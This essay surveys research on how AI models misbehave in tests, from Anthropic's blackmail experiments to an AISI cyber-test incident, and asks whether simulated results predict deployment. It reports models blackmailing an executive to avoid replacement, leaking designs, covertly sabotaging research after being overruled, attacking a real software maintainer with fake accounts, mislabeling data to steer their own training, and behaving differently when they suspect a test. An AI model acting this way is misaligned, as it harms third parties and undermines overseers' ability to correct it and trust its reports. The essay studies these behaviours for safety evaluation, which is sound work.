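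Lynch and colleagues describe a real incident in which an autonomous AI agent offered code to matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. When a human maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. The attack was just as public whether or not the agent was playing the part of a wronged programmer.

A model that is only playing a part can still do harm, but the fact that it is playing a part affects when we should expect harm. If a model blackmails people only when its instructions and emails read like a thriller, an agent that sorts invoices may never do it. However, an outsider who can email the agent might write such emails deliberately. In one of Anthropic's 2025 tests, a message claiming to come from a rival company asked for confidential documents. All 16 models shared documents in at least some runs, though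 they had no specific evidence that the message was genuine.

### Playing a different AI

A user can also prompt a model to portray another AI, such as one that runs a country's power grid in 2040 and secretly despises its operators. Like Claude Opus 4's transcript about paperclips, the scene mainly reflects descriptions of such machines in the training text and is almost no evidence of how future systems will behave.

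Such fiction might carry some information in one way. Nostalgebraist's essay *the void* raises the possibility that writing about dangerous AI influences which character a later model adopts. If so, the stories behind the 2040 scene could make future systems slightly more like it. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, agreed with most of the essay but doubted that talking about future alignment problems has a substantial effect. Even if it does, the scene adds little, because we could learn as much by reading the stories.

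The transcript can still be evidence about the model that wrote it. Suppose the prompt gives the model access to a real server and the character decides to delete its files. If the model deletes them, it has a serious fault, even if it was told to play a villain, because it let the role override the safety of a real system. The deletion shows the current model's limits, regardless of the story's 2040 setting.

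### The blackmail experiments

Anthropic's Summit Bridge demonstration used one model and a simulated desktop. For its main experiments, Anthropic rewrote the story as text and ran each version 100 times on each of 16 models from several developers. Each model played Alex, as in the demonstration, and no prompt contained instructions to do anything harmful.

The researchers varied two possible causes of misconduct. One was a conflict of goals, in which Alex's instructions were to serve American interests while the company was adopting a global outlook. The other was a threat to replace Alex the same day. In the version with a threat but no conflict, the emails said that the new system had the same priorities and simply worked better. A separate story about a military contractor gave the model a chance to leak confidential designs, with a conflict of goals but a guarantee that nobody would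 replace it. The table shows six of the models:

| Model | Blackmail, with conflict and threat | Blackmail, with threat only | Leak, with conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | about 0% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | about 0% | about 0% | 44% |

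A model's rate of misconduct varies with the scenario and the prompt. GPT-4.1 blackmailed in four out of five runs when it had a conflicting goal and almost never when it didn't, yet it leaked the designs nearly every time. Llama 4 Maverick looks safe in the first column, but a small addition to the prompt raised its blackmail rate to 12%.

Anthropic also ran control versions with neither a threat nor a conflict. No model blackmailed anyone, although the emails still revealed the affair. Only one model leaked anything, and it did so in only one run. This is good evidence that the threat and the conflict caused the misconduct in these stories.

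Claude Opus 4's rate of leaking also depended on its goal. It was 2% when the goal was to put ethical principles first and 84% when the goal was to protect individual autonomy. When the model faced both a threat and a conflict, instructions not to use personal affairs as leverage or disclose confidential information cut its blackmail from 96% to 37% and its leaks from 96% to 75%. The misconduct is hard to dismiss as obedience, because an obedient model would have followed these instructions.

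In another 500 runs, Anthropic told Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in a test or in real use. It called the situation a test in 64.8% of the runs and real in 21.4%, and took no position in the rest. It blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs it called real (about 59 of 107) and in 6.5% of those it called a test (about 21 of 324).

This counts against one simple version of the role-play account. If Opus 4 blackmailed people because it knew the story was fiction and played along, it should have done so more often when it wrote that it was in a test, but it did so less often. However, the researchers didn't control whether the model concluded that the scenario was real, so the difference doesn't prove that believing the story caused the blackmail. The model may have written that the scenario was real because that fit the drama it had already started writing.

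All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and Anthropic has since reported large improvements on the original blackmail tests.

### Did the story write itself?

nostalgebraist called the research "deeply, offensively unserious work", according to *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, a blog post about the dispute. The complaint was that Anthropic had built a story in which blackmail was the obvious next step. Anthropic's own description supports part of this. In the emails, employees had already tried to change the executive's mind, the chief executive and the board were out of reach, and anyone who took over from him would have agreed with him. Aengus Lynch, one of the researchers, said that the team had gone through hundreds of prompts to get there.

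Anthropic concedes that this may have created a "Chekhov's gun" effect, after the playwright's rule that a gun on the wall in the first act must go off later. Here, the gun is an email about an affair. The control runs show that the email alone doesn't lead to blackmail, but they can't show why the model resorts to blackmail when it faces a threat. Removing the threat takes away both any motive for self-preservation and the plot, so the blackmail should stop whether the model wants to survive or is completing the story. The control runs therefore barely favour either explanation.

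Lynch was struck that prompts tuned on a Claude model worked unchanged on models from other companies. *Tales of Agentic Misalignment* gives this result a lot of weight, since it means the behavior is less likely to be a quirk of one model. But the result fits both explanations. Models from different companies may share a tendency to protect their goals, or they may just have been trained on the same thrillers.

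nostalgebraist's main objection was less about realism than about a missing link to real harm. A useful test should name a situation that could arise, show that it would give the model similar text, and explain why the model's response would be harmful there. For the blackmail story, nostalgebraist couldn't tell what the real situation would be.

Hubinger replied that the aim was an existence proof. Anthropic had trained Claude not to do such things even in far-fetched situations, and Claude did them anyway without being told to, so the training had failed somewhere. He agreed that much of the behaviour probably comes from the model predicting what happens next in such a story. He thought this explained the behaviour but didn't excuse it, because all of a model's output comes from prediction, and nobody can be sure that a model never treats ordinary work as fiction. He described the project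 as a search for the most realistic setting that still produces misconduct, starting from unrealistic settings that produce it and realistic ones that don't.

nostalgebraist then tried more realistic versions and reported the results in the same discussion. There were three, each run ten times on Claude Opus 4. In these, a company planned to switch one feature of a product from Claude to an OpenAI model, on a reasonable schedule, and the staff behaved more professionally. One version left out the affair. Opus 4 blackmailed someone in only one of the 30 runs, but it accepted the switch without trying to undermine it in only about half. In other runs it spread word of the affair or made up technical reasons why the change was unsafe. nostalgebraist found this more alarming than Anthropic's results, because it was easier to imagine happening.

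The instructions contained a sentence, carried over from Anthropic's version, that told the model to consider what its situation meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. When nostalgebraist removed it from one of the new versions, none of ten runs showed any sign of self-preservation. In Anthropic's original story, the blackmail continued without it, as Lynch also reported, so the sentence was not the whole cause. But a developer could easily write something similar without expecting it to change how an agent responds to being replaced.

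Ten runs per version are too few to estimate a rate precisely, and nostalgebraist described the work as quick and rough. The work still advanced the argument, because nostalgebraist made the story more ordinary and found that one kind of misconduct nearly vanished while others remained.

### What talking apes can teach AI researchers

Summerfield and colleagues compare research on "scheming", in which an AI secretly pursues goals its developers don't want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee called Washoe, who learned 132 signs. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", which seemed to show that she could combine words to describe something new. But researchers kept no proper count of the combinations that made no sense, so nobody could say how often a sensible one would occur by chance.

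The excitement faded after the psychologist Herb Terrace analysed videos of his own chimpanzee, Nim, signing. They showed that trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence", of 16 signs, was a jumble of repeated requests for an orange.

Summerfield and colleagues see similar mistakes in AI research. In one famous anecdote, GPT-4 deceived a human worker into solving a puzzle meant to keep out bots. People who repeat it often omit that a researcher suggested hiring the worker and operated the website for the model. In a study of a model playing chess against a strong program, the researchers defined hacking the game to include unexpected moves, which may simply have been bad ones.

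They first recommend reporting how often a behaviour occurred and in what circumstances, instead of relying on a striking transcript. They also recommend control conditions that test a plain alternative explanation, such as "models tend to follow instructions". A menacing story can make such an explanation easy to miss. If a prompt tells a model to solve maths problems at all costs and also to shut down, the model's wavering may look like resistance to human control. A model might waver in the same way, without alarming anyone, if it were told to recommend one dessert and then informed that another is better.

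They also ask for a theory that defines in advance what would count as scheming, and for plain descriptions of what models do. For example, "The model sent a message threatening to reveal the affair" reports what happened, while "The model was willing to commit blackmail to survive" adds a claim about the model's desires, which needs separate evidence.

The blackmail study does fairly well on some of these points, since it reports rates from 100 runs, includes controls and has public code. It is weaker on theory, because it doesn't specify in advance which results would distinguish a desire to survive from the completion of a plot. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't tell how much of the blackmail came from self-preservation, faulty reasoning about the company's interests or suspicion of the set-up. But it also describes the models as intentionally choosing harm, the kind of wording Summerfield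 and colleagues object to.

Some safety researchers might answer that when the possible harm is catastrophic, even weak evidence should count. Summerfield and colleagues reply that the stakes shouldn't change how anyone judges the evidence. That seems right, but the stakes can change how to act on the evidence. A company that sees only a 5% chance that its agent would misuse private emails could still sensibly require a person to approve each message the agent sends.

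### What twenty runs can show

Lynch and colleagues published a new set of case studies in summer 2026. They invented workplaces where misconduct would do real harm, then used a tool called Petri to have another AI simulate the coworkers and surroundings. Whenever they found a striking transcript, they ran the same scenario 20 times on each of about a dozen models and had GPT-5.5 classify the results.

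In one scenario, the model plays a research agent at an AI company. It has objected to an experiment on ethical grounds, and its manager has overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the experiment in 11 of 20 runs while presenting the work as legitimate. In eight of the other nine runs, it intervened without permission but told the team. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once. The other ten models never did so in a total of 200 runs, although they often intervened without permission and told the team.

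How much could these counts change with another 20 runs? The Wilson method, which Lynch and colleagues use for their error bars, gives a 95% confidence interval for a proportion p observed in n runs:

interval = [p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For Gemini, p is 0.55 and n is 20, so the interval is (0.646 ± 0.238) ÷ 1.192, or about 34% to 74%. For a model that never interfered covertly in 20 runs, the interval is (0.096 ± 0.096) ÷ 1.192, or 0% to about 16%. A model with a 16% chance of interfering covertly in each run would still have about a 3% chance (0.84²⁰) of never doing so in 20 runs.

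Gemini's interval lies entirely above those of the ten models with no cases, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference. Kimi's single case gives an interval of about 1% to 24%, which overlaps with theirs, so the study doesn't show that Kimi is worse. Pooling the ten models' 200 runs with no cases gives an upper limit of about 2% on their average rate, though any one of them could have a much higher rate.

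These intervals describe one scenario, and the researchers had adjusted it mainly while testing Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Tuning can't be the whole explanation for Gemini's result, because Opus 4.5 received the same attention and never interfered covertly. But the other models might have done so in a story tuned on them. Results from three of the scenarios show how much the choice of story matters (number of runs out of 20):

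| Model | Covert interference with research | Tampering with company records | Leaking confidential information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 6 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0 | 20 | 1 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 13 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The middle column covers a scenario in which a company founder asks the model to help hide a suspicious payment from investors. DeepSeek V4 never secretly interfered with the research but tampered with the founder's records every time. Someone who ran only the research scenario would call Gemini the least trustworthy of these models, but would say the same of DeepSeek after running only the fraud scenario.

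Changes within a story can also affect a model's conduct. In the scenario about leaks, Opus 4.5 disclosed information more often in early versions, where a human colleague played a more active part. After the researchers revised the story, it didn't disclose information in any of the 20 runs.

### Existence, frequency and motive

An existence claim is useful mainly because it can refute a general one. If a developer believes that its training prevents a model from deceiving users, one clear transcript of unprompted deception proves the developer wrong, however strange the scenario. A transcript refutes much less if a researcher hinted at the deception, as in the story about GPT-4 and the human worker.

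A claim about frequency also needs to cover the situations that the model meets in real use:

rate in real use = sum over situations of P(misconduct | situation) × P(situation)

The 55% for Gemini estimates only the first factor, not the second, and only for a single situation that the researchers found by looking for misbehavior. Suppose a company's agents perform 100 million tasks a year. If one task in a million is like the research scenario, Gemini's rate implies about 55 cases of covert interference a year. If one in ten billion is, the company would expect to wait almost two centuries for a single case. To learn which figure to use, the company would have to study what its agents are asked to do, because running the scenario again, even 20,000 times, wouldn't show how often such tasks occur.

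The same model can also act so differently across runs that no single motive explains its behavior. In the fraud scenario, GPT-5.5 helped the founder in some runs and refused in others. In at least one run, it secretly warned the investors. A single transcript could support a story about an obedient, a principled or a rebellious AI, depending on the run.

Controlled comparisons can come closer to explaining a model's conduct. Lynch and colleagues gave models 18 transcripts in which an AI had refused an order on ethical grounds, and asked them to label the AI's behavior "compliant" or "non-compliant". The correct label was always "non-compliant". In one version, the instructions said that developers would use transcripts labeled "non-compliant" to train future models not to behave that way. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of 90 attempts. When the instructions said that developers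 would instead use the transcripts labeled "compliant" for this training, it gave the wrong label in 3.3% of attempts.

The transcripts and the correct answers stayed the same, so the stated consequence must have changed the labels. This is much stronger evidence than a model's written reasoning alone. It doesn't show that Claude models are worse judges than others in general, because the researchers chose refusals that Claude models tend to approve of. It also doesn't show whether Opus 4.8 wants to protect such refusals or plays a character who would. The difference hardly matters to a developer that uses the labels in training, since the labels are unreliable either way. It matters more for predicting what the model will do in untested situations.

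A similar comparison could help explain the blackmail. Researchers could keep the affair, the deadline and the unreachable board, but have the executive replace another firm's accounting software instead of the model. If the model mainly completes plots, it should still fairly often use the affair to stop the replacement. If it mainly protects itself, the blackmail should almost disappear.

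## Do models behave in simulations as they do in deployment?

To estimate how often a model will misbehave in deployment, researchers need its rate of misconduct in each situation it meets there. A simulation provides that rate only if the model behaves in it as it would in the real situation. Researchers often only ask the model what it would do, which is different from putting it in the situation, even a simulated one.

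### Saying and doing

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, examine safety tests that describe a situation in a few lines and have the model judge an action or choose one. In one of them, the model reads that it is a babysitter, and its options are to keep the child safe or to expose the child to something potentially lethal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that conclusions about AI agents from such tests depend on two assumptions:

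- Scaffold-generalization: the model's answers carry over to its behaviour inside a scaffold, the software that connects it to tools, memory and a stream of incoming information.
- Situation-generalization: the model's behaviour carries over from one real situation to the others that matter.

They concentrate on the first. In their main example, a model is told that its developer will retire it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and is asked whether it would. An agent in that position would have to infer these facts from a cheerful email about an upgrade, among other messages about lunch plans and a fire safety policy. Nobody would list its options or point out that one of them is wrong. The agent would act in many small steps, responding to the result of each, and its scaffold would prompt it to plan.

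The most direct evidence that a model's behavior doesn't always carry over from one scaffold to another comes from two studies. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that models which usually refuse harmful requests in a chat often carry out the same requests as agents, even when nobody tries to trick them. Kumar and colleagues found much the same with agents that operate a web browser. Other evidence is less relevant because it concerns a model's abilities rather than how it tends to behave. In one such study, access to tools raised a model's accuracy on questions about dates from 3.9% to 27.3%.

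Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call the evidence preliminary, and they accept that questionnaires may be valid for narrow risks in chats. They also suggest checking any safety test by trying it on models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave. The test's likelihood ratio would then compare the share of these models that it catches with the share of well-behaved models that it wrongly flags.

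### An attack during a test

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, came across an example of the gap between words and actions while measuring the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model. The model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network, but AISI had deliberately left the model connected to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations.

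In the worst run, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means reaching a target through software the target uses. It submitted malicious code to a project maintained by a stranger and created fake accounts to pressure that person into accepting it. AISI (2026) says the attempt caused no real-world harm. Mythos 5 had called the people it was attacking "personas" in its reasoning, as if the designers of the exercise had invented them.

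In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied the run afterwards for AISI, using only simulations. During a long task, a model periodically summarises its progress and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and replaced misleading words such as "personas" with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer's account predated the exercise and that the maintainer was not an authorised target. Starting from each version, they either let the model continue, with a simulator making up the results of its actions, or asked it about the maintainer.

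After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise, but it kept attacking. Even with all 16 clarifications, it continued in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three of 25 runs (95% confidence interval about 4% to 30%).

Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and behaviour was clear in only three models.

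This is better evidence against scaffold-generalization than a comparison of chats with agents, because the answer and the action started from the same summary. A likely reason for the gap is that the question draws the model's attention to the harm, while a model doing the task may not consider it. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs that ended in an attack contained any written reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

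### Arguments that all pointed the same way

When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for thinking otherwise. One of the most common was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, so the maintainer must be an AI. A human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file, so it is almost no evidence either way. In some answers, Mythos 5 took dates in 2026 as a sign that its surroundings were synthetic, although Anthropic had released it in June 2026.

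Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid argument for the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used them more often than any other model in the comparison, and more often as its attack went on. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" because the model seems to have interpreted the evidence to fit the conclusion that let it finish its task.

The maintainer's responses in these reruns really were simulated, so a model that noticed this would have been right to say so. But Mythos 5 considered whether its tool results were simulated in only 9% of the reruns, and its reasons were largely the same bad ones as at the start.

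### What the simulations reproduced

The reruns reproduced the attack, the claim that its target was simulated and the poor arguments for that claim. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions of some kind in 21% of the original runs (9 of 43), and it attacked in all of the reruns with 16 clarifications. But every rerun started after it had already chosen its target, so the reruns measure whether the model stops, not how often such attacks begin.

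To find out whether the behaviour was a one-off, the researchers wrote 100 new scenarios, each with a hacking exercise, a permitted target and a summary of failed attempts. They ran these in Petri, the auditing tool that Lynch and colleagues used for their case studies of summer 2026. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main reason it gave when it didn't:

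| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
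| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |

The two zeros at the bottom mean different things. GPT-5.5 didn't attack, mostly because it expected the attack to fail, so it might attack where success looked easier. Opus 4.8's rate may be too low because the model ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 runs.

GPT-6 Astra's 32% is hard to interpret because in 89% of runs the model correctly wrote that its tool results were fabricated. It might have acted differently on the real internet. The researchers left the model out of their main analysis of the incident for the same reason.

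Järviniemi and colleagues infer that Mythos 5's safety training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. They suspect that training rewarded reasoning that helped to complete tasks, whether or not it was sound. But they had no detailed information about the training, and they describe their evidence for this as relatively indirect. All the scenarios also concern hacking exercises, so the results may not apply to agents doing other work, such as sorting invoices.

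They advise other testers to treat misconduct as important evidence even when the model wrote that it was in a simulation. Mythos 5 wrote this about a real person. They also cite an OpenAI finding that models showed such awareness in 0.76% of internal deployment traffic, where the work was real. This weakens the defence that a misbehaving model was only playing a part, because the model might also mistake real work for a game.

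### When a model suspects a test

Anthropic's later models attacked far less than Mythos 5, but they wrote much more often that they might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Mythos 5 wrote this in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell whether the newer models are safer or better at recognising a test.

The problem is growing. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The model may not have believed this, but the remaining 4% of cases give testers little evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't consider the possibility.

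The measured rate of misconduct mixes two rates:

measured rate = share of runs with suspicion × rate when suspicious + share without × rate when not suspicious

A model that suspects it is being tested can look much safer or much more dangerous than it is. Suppose a model sabotages 40% of the tasks it thinks are real and 1% of those it suspects are tests. If it is suspicious in 96% of test runs and 1% of real tasks, the test gives a sabotage rate of 2.6%, while the rate on real tasks is 39.6%. Now suppose a second model is suspicious equally often but thinks nothing in a simulation matters, so it sabotages 40% of the tasks it suspects are simulated and 1% of the rest. The test gives a rate of 38.4%, while the rate on real tasks is 1.4%.

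As in the blackmail study, comparing suspicious runs with the others doesn't settle which is happening. To find out, researchers would have to change what the model believes and keep everything else the same. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the pseudonymous writer cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic's published assessment of Mythos 5.2 gives neither the direction nor the size of the overall effect of test awareness. Anthropic's tools for reading the model's internal activity did link awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5.

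A model can also suspect a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning. AISI's December report found that, without writing down any working, GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to a summary by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Earlier models could only solve problems that would take about six minutes. Newer models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. If a model can do that much reasoning without writing it down, a transcript that never mentions a test is weak evidence that the model didn't notice one.

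### Simulated users

Suppose the council wants an AI agent to handle requests for exemptions from its driving charge. Before residents use it, the council could test it by having a language model play hundreds of residents. The problems of simulating people would then cause errors in the test.

Seshadri and colleagues compared simulated customers with real ones from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on a standard set of online shopping tasks. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, reports that the agents' success rates varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which language model played the customer. An agent that completes 75% of tasks with one simulated customer may therefore be no better than an agent that completes 70% with another.

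Tests with the simulated customers underestimated agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. The council could therefore get an accurate overall score and still be wrong about which requests its agent can handle. The simulated customers were also more polite than real people and asked more questions.

The agents performed worse, and the simulated results were less accurate, for speakers of African American Vernacular English than for speakers of Standard American English. The gaps were wider among older speakers, and speakers of Indian English had similar problems. A test with simulated residents could therefore miss problems among the people the council's agent serves worst.

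A second simulator may not reveal the first one's errors. *SimVerity* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents that control the lights in a home. The simulator counted all 240 trials as successes, but a camera in a real home recorded 42 failures lasting less than a second. A second simulator never disagreed with the first on the cases they shared. Only the camera could reveal these failures, though such brief ones hardly matter with a lamp.

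### Training on the test

A developer whose model does badly in a test can train it on similar cases. In *Teaching Claude Why*, published in May 2026, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic found that this kind of training improved the model's test score but not its results in separate audits. The model had learned to do well in situations like those in the test, but its behavior had not improved in general.

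Such training can make a good score nearly worthless as evidence. Suppose 90% of well-behaved models and 30% of badly behaved ones pass a test, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of good behaviour. After developers train their models on similar cases, 99% of the well-behaved models and 95% of the badly behaved ones pass, and the ratio falls to 1.04. A failure would still favour bad behaviour by a ratio of 5 (5% ÷ 1%), but hardly any models would fail.

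This can happen even when developers don't copy a particular test, because ordinary safety training resembles some tests more than others. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young describe a study in which MacDiarmid and colleagues gave standard post-training to a model that already behaved badly. The model then did well in chat tests but still misbehaved in agentic tasks. Standard post-training consists largely of short exchanges, much like the chat tests.

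To keep a test informative, a developer has to exclude it and anything similar from training, which is difficult once the scenarios are public. For example, thousands of people have discussed the 2025 blackmail story online, so a new model may have read that the right answer is not to blackmail anyone.

### More realistic tests

One response to evaluation awareness is to make tests harder to recognise. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* distinguishes suspicion caused by the environment, such as odd-looking tools, from suspicion caused by the task. AISI ran ordinary coding tasks through an improved simulation, and three Claude models from 2025 couldn't reliably distinguish the results from records of real work. They could still recognise the alignment tests, because real programming work rarely includes a chance to sabotage safety research.

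*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) presents two further methods for Petri. In the first, the "auditor", the AI that simulates the surroundings, drafts each message or tool result, and a second copy of the tested model criticises the drafts. The auditor revises them, and the copy picks the version that looks most like real use. The second method runs the tested model inside a real coding product, such as Claude Code, so that at least its instructions and tools are genuine.

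To measure realism, the researchers showed the model one transcript of an audit and one of real use, and asked which was more realistic. A model that couldn't tell them apart would choose the audit 50% of the time. The first method raised the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the audit from 10% to 26%, but the rate rose only from 2% to 7% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5. In coding tests, combining both methods worked best for every model, though GPT-5.5 reached only 9%.

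Suspicious tasks explain only part of the remaining gap. When the researchers started audits with the opening messages of 50 real coding sessions, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 chose the audit less than 20% of the time, whichever single method the researchers used. But recognising an audit when asked to look for one is easier than noticing it in the middle of a job, so this measure probably overstates awareness, while counting the suspicions that models write down understates it.

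Greater realism also changed the kind of misconduct, so a company that relied on the cruder tests would have guarded against the wrong problems. In crude scenarios where GPT-5.5 found wrongdoing and couldn't reach a human, it often took drastic steps that nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator. It did this less in the realistic versions, which put less pressure on it and gave it someone to contact. Sonnet 4.6 was more likely to go along with harmful requests in the realistic versions, because the requests came up gradually during routine work.

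Ahlqvist and colleagues also cite Lindner and colleagues, who found that Google's Gemini agents committed almost no sabotage once the tests were more realistic and nudged them less. Greater awareness of being tested is unlikely to explain the drop, since realistic tests should be harder to recognise. The set-up probably caused some of the earlier sabotage.

### Forecasts from real conversations

Researchers can also make a test realistic by taking its situations from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI took a random sample of ChatGPT conversations with an existing model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. Another model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misconduct, such as deceiving the user about tool use. The researchers used the share of bad replies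 to forecast the rate after release, and could later check the forecast against real traffic.

The situations are taken from real use. They occur about as often in the sample as they do in deployment, so nobody has to guess how common each one is. They also look real, and the new models suspected they were being tested about as rarely in the sample as they did after release.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations across four releases in the GPT-5 series. Predicted and actual rates of misconduct had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The forecasts for disallowed content were right about the direction of change 92% of the time when the rate of a kind of misconduct changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's usual tests, built from prompts that had caused trouble before, were right 54% of the time.

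A correlation of 0.91 is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misconduct are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the researchers also compared the simulation with a baseline that assumed each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. Overall, the simulation was no more accurate than the baseline. Many rates had barely changed. Developers most need warning of large changes, and the simulation was closer than the baseline for eight of the 11 rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

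The forecast was furthest off for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the rewards used in training. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. To find the cause, the researchers had GPT-5.4 write new replies to conversations from its own deployment. The biggest errors remained, so they came mainly from differences between the test set-up and the real product, such as simulated tools, rather than from changes in what users asked. If the test had copied the product perfectly, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

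Outside researchers can't see a company's traffic, but Williams and colleagues found that public collections of chats also gave useful, though weaker, forecasts. They left out business accounts and conversations with attached files, so the results apply mostly to ordinary chats. Agents' behavior is harder to forecast because their next step depends on files and websites that may have changed since the original conversation.

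The method also needs very large samples to detect rare misconduct. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of something that happens once in 100,000 conversations, a researcher needs about 300,000 conversations. Something that happens once in a million requires about three million, more than twice as many as in the whole study. An attack on a stranger's software might be rarer still, so researchers who want to study it have to construct the situation and find out whether the model treats it as real.
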